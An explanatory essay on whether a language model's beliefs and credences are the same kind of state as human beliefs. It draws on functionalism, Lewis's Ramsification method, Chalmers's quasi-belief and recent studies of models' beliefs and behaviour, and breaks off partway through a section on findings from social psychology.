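# When a language model's belief counts as the same kind of state as a human belief

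## What it means to call a model's belief the same state as a human's

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Users often say that a model knows or believes things, and so do many of the scientists who study these models. Philosophers of mind disagree about what "belief" means here. The word might refer to the same type of mental state that people have, a different state that looks like it from outside, or no particular inner state at all.

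A user asks a model who directed *Fight Club*, and the model answers "David Fincher". A film-goer gives the same answer because she believes that Fincher directed the film. Is the model in that same state when it answers?

### How a model arrives at "David Fincher"

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use this question to explain how a language model processes text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space, and tokens that appear in similar contexts get nearby positions. The vectors then pass through a stack of processing blocks, each of which recomputes them using the other tokens in the text.

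A model's activations are the numbers its blocks compute for a particular text, so they change with each input. Its weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how each block computes, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Developers set the weights through training, in which the network predicts the next token across a huge amount of internet text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers don't enter facts about film directors by hand, but a network that has to continue "The director of *Fight Club* is" correctly will tend to end up with weights that make "David" likely, and "Fincher" likely after that.

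At the end of the stack, every token in the vocabulary gets a score, or logit. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model writes "David" and then "Fincher" by this procedure alone.

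The probability of "Fincher" is the probability that this token comes next in a text, which is different from the model's confidence that Fincher directed the film. It also depends on the temperature. If there were only two candidate tokens, with logits of 3 and 1, the first would have a probability of about 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.73 at a temperature of 2, even though the weights and the input are the same.

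### Belief and the functionalist's definition of it

To believe that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is to take that proposition to be true, in a way that guides what one infers, says and does. Belief, desire and intention are all propositional attitudes, which are mental relations to a proposition. A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is fairly sure that Fincher directed the film might have a credence of 0.9.

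Some attitudes are active and others are dormant, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests that a neural network's activations would encode its active attitudes and its weights the dormant ones. On this view, the model's belief about Fincher, if it has one, is stored in the weights between conversations and becomes active when somebody asks.

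A brain and a computer chip have little physically in common, so a person and a model can share a type of mental state only if the type doesn't depend on the material. Functionalists think it doesn't. On their view, a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it helps to produce. They call the physical or computational state that fills this role its realiser. Similarly, either a pendulum or a quartz crystal can keep time in a clock. When different realisers fill the same mental role, philosophers call this multiple realisation.

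The film-goer's belief has a role of this sort. She acquired it from the credits, and it would weaken if she saw someone else's name on the poster. Combined with her belief that Fincher also made *Seven*, it leads her to conclude that the same man made both films, and combined with a wish to win a pub quiz, it leads her to write down his name. If some state of the model had this kind of role, a functionalist could call it a belief even though it consists of numbers in a data centre. Multiple realisation makes this possible, but it gives no reason to think that any model has such a state.

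Keeling and Street add computationalism, the thesis that the states which fill these roles are computational, and they point out that one can hold both theses about credences alone. Someone who does so can still deny that models feel anything. This restriction is useful because the question of consciousness is much less settled. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) calculated illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious. They got values from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence, and they warn against treating even that range as an empirical finding.

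### Three things the same sentence can mean

"The model believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" can mean that this description is useful for predicting and explaining what the model does. An observer who uses it will expect the model to include *Fight Club* in a list of Fincher's films and to object when a user credits the film to Quentin Tarantino.

The sentence can also mean that something inside the model resembles a belief. For instance, a pattern in the activations might differ between true and false sentences about the film. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) addresses this claim by proposing conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as "belief-like".

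Or it can mean that the model is in the same type of state as the film-goer. This much stronger claim is the one in dispute when people ask whether models really believe anything in the human sense. People often cite evidence of usefulness or resemblance to support it. That evidence is sometimes relevant, but it never establishes by itself that the states are the same.

### Credences and "schmedences"

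Scientists who evaluate language models regularly report how confident a model is in its answer. Keeling and Street argue that these reports are generally meant literally. They start from the fact that the reports read like ordinary descriptions and include measurements, which would be odd if nobody thought there was anything to measure.

They then reject two ways of explaining away this talk of confidence. The first is that "75% confident" is shorthand for a token probability. But scientists ascribe confidence in propositions about all sorts of things, not only in propositions of the form "this token follows that one". The second is that scientists only want a well-calibrated number, so that 80% of the statements marked "80%" turn out to be true, and don't mind whether it reflects anything inside the model. That would be enough for some engineering purposes, but many of these researchers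 say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they worry that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. This worry makes little sense unless the model has a real level of confidence that the imitation might misrepresent.

Economists sometimes use "credence" in a thinner sense, for a number they derive from an agent's pattern of choices. Keeling and Street don't think this is what the scientists mean either. Researchers usually rely on what models report and how often they repeat an answer, rather than on consistent choices, and they hope the numbers will give insight into how a model processes a question.

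The scientists are ascribing a psychologically real state to the model, and Keeling and Street read them as meaning the same kind of state as a human credence. Keeling and Street coin the word "schmedences" for states a model might have instead, which resemble credences in certain respects but are of a different kind. For the model to have credences proper, the state has to play the same causal and explanatory role in the model's cognition that credence plays in a person's.

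The state behind the model's answer would be a schmedence if, for example, it registered only how often writers mention Fincher near the title *Fight Club*. It would produce the right answer, and it would come in degrees, as confidence does. But a widely repeated joke that Tarantino made the film would change it more than a single correction from the studio would, and it might play no part in working out who else has worked with the film's director. Most people would hesitate to call this the same state as the film-goer's. The hard cases are closer to belief, and the term "schmedence" doesn't help with them, because it doesn't specify how much of belief's role a state can lack before it counts as a different kind of state.

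The argument about literal meaning also has a limited reach, because it concerns what scientists claim, and they could all be mistaken. Its support for sameness of kind in particular is rather thin. Keeling and Street rely on a passage in which researchers compare models to exam students who choose the same answer with different degrees of certainty, and that analogy doesn't commit the researchers to much. In a later paper, *Deflating Deflationism*, the two philosophers and their colleagues defend a more relaxed practice (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). They think people may ascribe beliefs to models, much as they do to animals, without implying that the states are equivalent to human ones, provided they are clear that they are using an undemanding account of belief. Someone can follow that advice and remain neutral on whether the states are of the same kind.

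Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models report about themselves, because training makes models good at reproducing human language whether or not the reports are true. A better argument starts from models' abilities. Some models can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe its layout, and the best explanation may be that they have degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language may explain the performance just as well.

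There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, to tell true sentences from false ones at better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. Keeling and Street observe that a probe would also succeed on a system with desires about the sentences, if the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the sentences' truth. Even a belief-like signal might not come in degrees, as a credence must. Goldstein and Levinstein, two philosophers fairly sympathetic to the idea that language models have a psychology, also call the data "not decisive".

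### Quasi-belief

Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets people use the vocabulary of belief without settling these questions. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems that users converse with as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". He defines the term in his paper of the same name, which Congdon (2025) quotes at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A system quasi-believes a proposition if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists think meeting this condition is what belief is. Chalmers uses the condition only to define a new word since, he says, most philosophers doubt that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief.

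The model that names Fincher easily qualifies as having a quasi-belief about *Fight Club*. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, has quasi-beliefs about the size of the flat. Chalmers accepts this and calls quasi-beliefs "cheap".

Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to have. Even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about whoever was typing. He also complains that a prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, which to him looks more like prediction tied to a context than like psychology. He concludes that we still have to find out whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. That seems right, but it is hardly an objection, because the term is meant to postpone that question. A more likely problem is that people will misuse the term. Chalmers's definition allows the claim "it has quasi-beliefs,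 whether or not they are real", but not "it only has quasi-beliefs", which denies the sameness claim and needs an argument.

Chalmers raises a different difficulty in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He suspects that the word "belief" can refer to several related notions, and that disputes over which one is real belief are partly about how to use the word. This is a reason to specify the role a belief is meant to play before asking whether a model has a state that plays it, so that the answer depends on the model rather than on the choice of definition.

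### What useful descriptions leave undecided

The evidence for the usefulness claim has become quite strong. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for sixteen outputs, some of which were probability estimates and most of which were decisions, including bets. They hypothesized that all sixteen depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict others.

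For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, so their success doesn't seem to depend on reducing a more complicated pattern to one dimension.

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, and that models may implement the abstraction differently from humans. An observer infers the hidden number from a model's outputs, and either a credence or a sufficiently well-behaved schmedence could produce the pattern in those outputs. The results still matter for sameness because they rule out one way in which it could have failed. If a model's estimates and bets were unrelated, it would be hard to see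 how any state of the model could function as a belief.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue on behalf of interpretationists that when attributing beliefs to a model explains its behaviour well, this is direct evidence that the model has them. Functionalists who care about what happens between input and output need to examine the model's internal states. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes, and then criticises, the familiar procedure of finding an internal state, checking whether it performs the functions that common sense assigns to belief rather than to desire or intention, and concluding that it is a belief if it does.

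Each part of that procedure involves a choice. One first has to define belief by its role, choose the psychological theory that supplies the role, and decide which further requirements on a believer are fair. One should look for a candidate state in the model only after settling these, and then test it by intervening on it and by watching behaviour. If a state passes, the remaining question is whether humans and models form a natural kind with respect to belief, so that what psychologists learn about belief in one can support conclusions about the other.

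## How to define belief by its role

Functionalists have to specify the role of belief before they can say whether a model has beliefs, and sceptics need that specification too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified, human-like beliefs and recommends using words like "belief" only for carefully specified functional roles.

The usual way to specify a role is Ramsification, named after Frank Ramsey, who showed how to replace a theory's new terms with variables. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis turned Ramsey's idea into a general method of definition, and in 1972 he applied it to the mind.

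### The detective's story

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a story about a murder in a country house. A detective tells the people gathered there that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they can follow the story because it gives each name a role. The detective could have explained the death just as well without the names, by beginning "There are three people such that...", and this version is called the Ramsey sentence of the original story.

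Suppose the company then learns that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things and that no other trio did. They have to conclude that X is Plum. It isn't an extra assumption that they adopt because it is tidy, since it follows from what "X" means and what they have found out. Lewis thinks that scientists identified light with electromagnetic radiation in the same way, and that they will one day identify mental states with neural states by the same argument:

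- Belief is the state that plays a certain causal role (by definition).
- A certain neural state plays that role (by discovery).
- So belief is that neural state.

Common-sense psychology takes the place of the detective's story here. Lewis calls it a myth that a prehistoric genius invented beliefs to explain behaviour, but his working hypothesis is that our mental words mean what they would mean if the myth were true. He admits that he hasn't tested this hypothesis. Someone who rejects it as an account of everyday English can still use the method to state exactly what they mean by "belief".

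### A toy theory of belief and desire

Common-sense psychology contains an enormous number of platitudes, but six are enough to show how the method works. Here $s$ is any subject, $p$ and $q$ are any propositions, and $a$ is any act.

1. **Evidence.** Signs that $p$ is true tend to make $s$ believe that $p$.
2. **Inference.** If $s$ believes that $p$, and believes that if $p$ then $q$, then $s$ tends to form the belief that $q$.
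3. **Action.** If $s$ desires that $q$, and believes that doing $a$ would bring it about that $q$, then $s$ tends to do $a$.
4. **Assertion.** If $s$ believes that $p$, and desires that a questioner get the right answer about $p$, then $s$ tends to produce a sentence that means that $p$.
5. **Revision.** If $s$ believes that $p$ and then meets stronger signs that $p$ is false, $s$ tends to stop believing that $p$.
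6. **Memory.** If $s$ believes that $p$ and meets no signs against it, $s$ tends to go on believing that $p$.

*Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) places memory and the interaction of belief and desire at the mind's core, and perception and the will at its periphery, where the mind meets everything else. The clauses on evidence and revision link belief to perception, those on action and assertion link it to behaviour, and those on inference and memory describe its role in the core.

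A serious theory would have many more clauses, and we would have to decide whether to take them from common sense or experimental psychology. The steps from theory to definition are the same either way.

### From the theory to the definition

Lewis divides a theory's vocabulary in two. The T-terms are the ones the theory introduces, here "believes" and "desires". The O-terms are the old ones people already understood, such as "sign", "sentence", "does" and "tends". We can write the six clauses, joined by "and", as $T(B, D, o)$, where $B$ is belief, $D$ is desire and $o$ stands for all the O-terms.

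The first step is to replace "believes" with the variable $x$ and "desires" with $y$ throughout. The action clause becomes "if $s$ stands in $y$ to $q$, and stands in $x$ to the proposition that doing $a$ would make $q$ true, then $s$ tends to do $a$." The result, $T(x, y, o)$, is a description that a pair of states may or may not fit.

The second step is to claim that some pair does fit it:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\; T(x, y, o)$$

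This is the Ramsey sentence of the toy theory. In English, it begins "There are two states such that signs that $p$ is true tend to put a subject in the first state towards $p$..." and continues through all six clauses. It has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original theory, so we lose no predictions about what people will do when we replace the mental words.

The Ramsey sentence can't define "belief", because the word no longer occurs in it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed adding a conditional: if any states fit the theory, then belief and desire are states that fit it. Lewis wanted an explicit definition, and he got one by requiring that exactly one pair fit:

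$$B = \iota x\,\exists y\,\forall x'\,\forall y'\,\big[\,T(x', y', o) \leftrightarrow (x' = x \wedge y' = y)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\iota$ means "the". Belief is the first member, $x$, of the only pair of states $(x, y)$ that fits the theory, and desire is the second member, $y$.

Belief is defined partly by its effects in combination with desire, and desire partly by its effects in combination with belief. This isn't circular, because the right-hand side of the formula contains neither word. The theory describes the whole pattern at once, and each term gets its meaning from its place in that pattern. Lewis calls this "a package deal" in *Reduction of Mind*.

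*How to Define Theoretical Terms* gives the example of a machine whose users at first know only some laws of the form "when the machine is in this state, that input sends it into another state and produces this output". Later somebody works out the machine's internal structure, finds which mechanical states obey the laws, and so discovers what the states were all along. Researchers who study the inside of a language model are trying to do something similar. But Lewis's example depends on an account of the machine complete enough to show that no other set of states obeys the laws, and nobody has such a complete account of a large language model.

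### Why inputs and outputs keep their ordinary names

Only the mental terms become variables. The O-terms, such as "sign", "sentence" and "does", keep their usual meanings, which connect the Ramsey sentence to things like film credits and pub quizzes. If we replaced them too, the Ramsey sentence would claim only that some things stand in some pattern of relations to other things, and all sorts of systems without minds would fit it. Some philosophers object that a Ramsey sentence is too easy to satisfy even when the O-terms keep their meanings, which is one reason to test its causal claims by intervention.

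In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, an O-term can be any term that people understood before the theory arrived, including mathematical terms and "because". It doesn't have to describe something observable, but it must keep the same meaning even when it applies to the theory's own hidden entities. The philosopher John Winnie had announced a proof that no scientific theory can have just one realisation. Lewis accepts the proof but replies that it works only if a term like "is bigger than" can change its meaning when it applies to things nobody can observe.

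A careless choice of O-terms could settle the question about language models by accident. If the evidence clause mentioned retinas and the assertion clause mentioned vocal cords, no model could satisfy either. Lewis faced the same difficulty with space aliens. The description "You kicked the ball to your teammate" presupposes that you had beliefs and desires. Giving the angle of your knee and the speed of your foot avoids that presupposition, but ordinary people don't know these figures, and they would never fit an alien with a different body. Lewis suggests a description in between: your body moved in a way that would have brought a ball within a teammate's reach if both had been suitably placed.

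One can describe a model's output the same way. The model produced a string of characters from which a reader of English would learn that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. This description doesn't assume that the model meant anything by the string, and it fits the film-goer's handwriting equally well.

### Attitude and content

There are as many possible beliefs as there are propositions, so a theory can't have a separate term for each one. In a footnote, Lewis treats belief as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in degrees centigrade is a single relation between objects and numbers. The toy theory also treats belief this way. Its clauses hold for every $p$, so one definition covers the beliefs about Fincher and Paris, as well as beliefs nobody has had yet.

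The definition still doesn't explain why a particular inner state is the belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and not the belief that Tarantino did. Hartry Field, in "Mental Representation" (1978), dealt with this by splitting the problem in two:

$$s \text{ believes that } p \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists r\,\big[\,s \text{ holds } r \text{ in the belief way} \,\wedge\, r \text{ means that } p\,\big]$$

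Here $r$ is an inner representation. Its functional role can explain the attitude, but the content needs a theory of meaning. Brian Loar made a related division in *Mind and Meaning* (1981). He used propositions to label functional roles, and gave a separate account of what makes the labelled states true or false.

The content part is comparatively easy for language agents, which are programs that give a language model a written memory and let it plan and act. Their memories consist of English sentences, which, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out, clearly have meanings and directly influence what the agents do. For a pattern in a language model's activations, both the content and the role are uncertain, and the pattern can fail on either. It might represent that Fincher directed the film but function as a record of what the user thinks, which the model uses to agree with the user. Or it might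 guide inference and speech just as a belief does, while representing only that the two names often occur together. A probe could succeed in both cases, even though neither pattern would be a belief.

Part of what makes an ordinary belief report true lies outside the believer's head. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, discusses Pierre, who thinks that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. That thought is part of Pierre's psychology, but it is about London because his information came from there. If the information had come from Bristol, his psychology would have been the same, but his belief would have been about Bristol. Similarly, "the model believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is true only if a pattern in the model is connected to a particular man, presumably through the training text. Lewis's definition is meant to cover only the part in the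 head, so using it to compare a person with a model leaves out these outside connections.

### States that almost fit

People forget things, overlook what follows from their beliefs and keep opinions that the evidence now contradicts. If belief had to fit a detailed psychological theory perfectly, humans probably wouldn't have any beliefs. The same problem arises if Lewis's detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 when Y was there at 11:37. Strictly, his story is then true of nobody. But "X", "Y" and "Z" should still name the trio who fit the corrected story, because they are near-realisers of the original and no other trio comes as close.

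For common-sense psychology, Lewis builds this tolerance into the theory. He takes every combination that contains most of the platitudes and joins these combinations with "or", instead of joining all the platitudes with "and". A state then has to satisfy at least one combination. If "most" of the six toy clauses means at least four, there are 22 combinations: fifteen of four clauses, six of five, and one of all six.

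This treats every clause as equally important, which is hard to defend. Many philosophers would say that a state that plays no part in inference is much further from belief than one whose owner never talks. Weighting the clauses allows for such differences. The weights below are illustrative, not measured. They add up to 12 in both columns, and the pass mark is 9.

A model could have a state that responds to evidence in a conversation, supports inferences, and guides what the model says and does. But that state could also stay the same when later evidence contradicts it, and often disappear before the conversation ends even when no evidence contradicts it.

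| Clause | Does the state satisfy it? | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Inference | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Action | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Assertion | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Revision | No | 2 | 3 |
| Memory | No | 1 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **9 (passes)** | **6 (fails)** |

The state narrowly passes on the first weighting and clearly fails on the second, although the model is the same. A second state, which failed only inference and assertion, would score 8 on the first weighting and 9 on the second. So changing the weights can reverse which of the two states passes.

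A single score also doesn't show how well a state satisfies each clause or whether any clause is essential. The clauses describe tendencies, so a state that leads to the appropriate act 95% of the time satisfies the action clause better than one that does so 60% of the time. Some clauses may be so important that satisfying the others can't make up for failing them. Lewis allows for this possibility with a clause about introspection, that nobody ever believes they are in pain unless they are, though he neither endorses nor rejects treating it as essential. If inference were essential to belief, a state that failed the inference clause would not count as a belief even if it scored 9 points.

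If the definition is supposed to capture what "belief" means in English, competent speakers are the authority on how much weight each clause should get. One could ask them about cases in which a state satisfies some clauses and fails others, but their usage may not decide every case. Lewis expects analyses to run into "semantic indecision" about how well a state must fit to deserve its name. He compares this to "dephlogisticated air", a term from a mistaken theory of burning, and supposes there is no fact about whether it named oxygen or named nothing.

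Psychologists could instead choose weights by measuring how much each clause helps to explain what people do. Researchers could also stipulate weights for a particular study, but they would have to do so before they saw how the model scored. However the weights are chosen, a weighting on which ordinary human beliefs fail is wrong, because human beliefs are the standard of comparison. Within that limit, it makes sense to score the state under every weighting that somebody has seriously defended. If the state passes under all of them, the dispute about weights doesn't matter. If it passes under only some, as the imagined state does, the definition hasn't settled whether it counts as a belief.

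### When two states fit equally well

Suppose that two patterns in one model both score 9, and nothing else scores as high. Lewis's definition refers to *the* state that fits, which assumes there is only one. In his papers of 1970 and 1972, he held that when two states fit, the term names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. It is hard to accept that a model with one good candidate would have beliefs but a model with two would have none. By the time of *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis preferred to say that the term is ambiguous between the two states.

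His postscripts to "Radical Interpretation" suggest a way to handle this. When two interpretations of a person are equally good, one can attribute only the beliefs on which both agree and treat the rest as indeterminate. (He also mentions a more daring option, attributing every belief on either list.) If both patterns in the model register Fincher as the director, it doesn't matter which pattern is its belief. If one registers Fincher and the other Tarantino, then on the cautious option there is no fact about which of them the model believes directed the film.

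Adding clauses to the theory might rule out all but one of the tied pairs of states, since fewer pairs will usually fit a more demanding description. But *How to Define Theoretical Terms* notes that, for theories in general, a stronger theory is also more likely to fit nothing.

When we compare species, two different states may also play belief's role, such as a neural state in the film-goer and an activation pattern in the model. This can happen even if neither the film-goer nor the model has two states tied for the role. Lewis anticipated this in another footnote, where he allows that an identity between a mental state and a physical one might hold only for a given species, or even a given person.

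### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis worked out this relativity in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) using two imaginary characters. When someone pinches the Martian, he groans and pulls away as a human would, but his body is hydraulic, and the state that makes him do this is the inflation of cavities in his feet. The madman is human and is in the neural state that is pain in other people, but in him it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it.

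Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, and Alward (2004) explains how he did so in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*. On his account, a state is pain *for a population* if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain in that population's members. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the population appropriate to him. In *Identifying Pain*, Eichman (2005) compares this with being tall, which we usually judge relative to some group, such as basketball players.

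Lewis extends the treatment to belief with the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state normally stores a certain number in register 17, but in one defective unit the state doesn't have its normal role. We would still say that this unit has the number in the register when it is in that state, because the state stores that number in calculators of its type. By the same reasoning, suppose that a pattern plays the role of a belief in a language model, and that further training of one copy cuts the pattern off from everything it used to influence. If the unaltered copies are the appropriate population, the altered copy still has the belief.

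But which population is appropriate for a language model? Lewis gives four considerations that count in favour of a population: it is the human population, the individual belongs to it, the individual is unexceptional in it, and it is a natural kind. Alward shows that these give no clear answer for an artificially intelligent robot. Two favour the population of similarly designed robots, since the robot belongs to it and is unexceptional in it. The other two favour the human population.

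To choose the robots as the relevant population, one has to give more weight to the individual being unexceptional in the population than to the population being human. The madman's case requires the opposite ranking. Otherwise, the relevant population for him might be a wider biological group in which his neural state usually does what it does in him, and he wouldn't be in pain. Alward concludes that the view may be impossible to save. *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012) defends a new version of it, arguing that only this theory can explain cases in which it is plausibly indeterminate whether something is in pain.

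Whether a language model has beliefs would depend heavily on the choice of population. The model has no beliefs if it is judged by the human population, because it has no neurons to be in the right state, but it might have many if it is judged by a population of similar models.

### What "same state" has to mean

For Lewis, the word "belief" names the realiser, the concrete state that fills the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes that he called his theory an identity theory. On this reading, the film-goer's belief and the model's belief, if it has one, are different states. Each is called "belief" relative to its own population, just as two people can each be "the mayor" in their own cities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) describes a pain that someone recognises when it comes back as "the same realizer of the same role", whereas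 a human and a model could share at most the role.

Other functionalists take belief to be the role property, which is the property of being in some state or other that fills the role:

$$s \text{ believes that } p \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists x\,\exists y\,\big[\,T_s(x, y, o) \,\wedge\, s \text{ stands in } x \text{ to } p\,\big]$$

The subscript means that $x$ and $y$ must play their roles in $s$. The two mayors are different people, but they share the single property of being a mayor. Lewis draws this kind of distinction in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. He notes that a theoretical term may name different properties in different possible worlds, while "the property of having" whatever the term names can be the same property in all of them. The distinction works equally well for different populations in one world.

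We need the role reading to ask whether a model's belief is the same type of state as a human's. On the realiser reading, the answer is no before anyone has examined a model, because neurons aren't activations. The answer would also be no for the Martian, even if he thought just as humans do. The dispute over whether models really believe things isn't about whether they contain neurons, so the realiser reading doesn't address it.

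Defenders of the realiser reading are right that a particular neural state moves the film-goer's hand when she writes down "Fincher", not the general property of having some state that plays a role. This is compatible with the role reading, which compares whether the realiser in the model plays the same causal role as the realiser in the film-goer.

The role reading doesn't settle whether a model's belief is the same kind of state as a human's. A short theory like the toy one defines a broad type that a model might easily share with us, and each added clause narrows it. Near-realisers cause a further difficulty. Suppose one state fails revision and memory, and another fails evidence and assertion. On the first weighting both score 9 and pass, so both count as belief. Yet the only clauses they both satisfy are inference and action, which are worth 6 points, below the pass mark. The two states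 would belong to one type while sharing only half of its role by weight. Anyone who claims that a human and a model share the state should therefore specify which clauses both satisfy.

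## Which psychological theory should fix the role

The six clauses of the toy theory all come from common sense. An experimental psychologist would write a different list, and a language model's state could satisfy one list but not the other. So the choice of theory may settle, before anyone has examined the model, whether it believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

Lewis took the theory's clauses from platitudes that everybody accepts. Other philosophers take them from laboratory findings, or from how believers tend to act, reason and feel. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains what it does, whether or not it has an inner state with a particular role.

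### What everybody knows about belief

Functionalists who take their clauses from common sense are called analytic functionalists. Porot and Mandelbaum explain in *The Science of Belief* that a generalisation qualifies as a common-sense platitude only if people know it, or could easily know it, and also know that everyone else does. One such platitude is that someone who sees an elephant in front of her will believe there is an elephant there. A law that only psychologists know doesn't qualify, even if it is true.

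Clauses as obvious as these require very little of a believer's internal workings. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, applies them to language agents and their written memories. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent records what it observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". The language model scores these memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

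Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent believes that $p$ when its memory stream contains a sentence meaning that $p$. The agent's designers built it so that these sentences would work as the platitudes about belief describe. Lewis's version of functionalism therefore implies "more or less directly" that language agents can have beliefs.

This inference is not quite secure, because a system may not work as its designers intended. Suppose an agent has recorded that the party starts at five, and then hears that it starts at six. If both sentences stay in memory, whether the agent turns up on time will depend on which one the program retrieves. An agent that often retrieved the wrong one would fit the revision clause poorly. But Lewis accepts near-realisers, which fit the role only approximately, so an otherwise good candidate could still qualify.

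The result also doesn't carry over to a language model without a memory file, because the candidate beliefs there are patterns of activations or weights that someone first has to find. In Smallville, anyone can read the candidate beliefs in the file.

### What experiments add to the platitudes

Psychofunctionalists take the role from the empirical study of the mind. Porot and Mandelbaum compare this to the study of gold. People could identify gold by its appearance long before chemists discovered what samples of it have in common. Similarly, psychologists start with a rough, common-sense idea of which states are beliefs, then discover through research what belief is. Their discoveries may be surprising, and analytic functionalism could never include a surprising discovery in its definition of belief.

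For a long time psychofunctionalists had hardly any discoveries to offer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, admit that the only law their predecessors proposed was the familiar one that people do what they believe will get them what they want. They blame philosophers for ignoring social psychology, and they draw on it for a longer list:

- People acquire beliefs automatically.
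- Evidence against a belief causes discomfort, which people are motivated to relieve.
- People change their beliefs in ways that relieve this discomfort.
- Beliefs get stronger over time if left alone, and stronger still with repetition.
- The more often a belief becomes active, the easier it is to activate again.

A language model's beliefs may lack some of the features that a psychological theory attributes to human beliefs. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a belief stored in them can't get stronger between conversations. Nobody has established that a model feels discomfort about anything, either. If every feature were required, a model's belief would not count as the same kind of state as a human belief, even if the model reasoned perfectly.

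How much should this count against the model? That depends partly on how good the human evidence is, and it is uneven.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes a 1993 experiment in which Gilbert and his colleagues gave people a fictional police report with some details marked as false. Participants who had to do a distracting task at the same time recommended longer sentences when the false details were incriminating and shorter ones when they favoured the accused. They had apparently reasoned from details that the report marked as false. But Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in "Believe It or Not", found that the effect disappeared for statements whose falsity was itself informative. The claim that people automatically believe whatever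 they understand is therefore too strong, as it stands, to include in the role.

**Perseverance after debriefing.** In "Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception" (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters gave them scores unrelated to their answers, and later told them so. Participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low scores rated theirs. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such impressions outlast their evidence. Other researchers have found similar effects, so this is one of the sturdier findings, but the clause about perseverance has to account for the kind of debriefing people receive.

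**Dissonance reduction.** In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe at length, participants did a dull task that involved turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either \$1 or \$20 to tell the next people in line that it was fun. Afterwards, the participants paid \$1 said they liked the task more than those paid \$20 did. According to dissonance theory, \$20 was enough to justify the lie but \$1 wasn't, so for the participants paid \$1, lying conflicted with their view of themselves as good people. They resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun and that they therefore hadn't lied.

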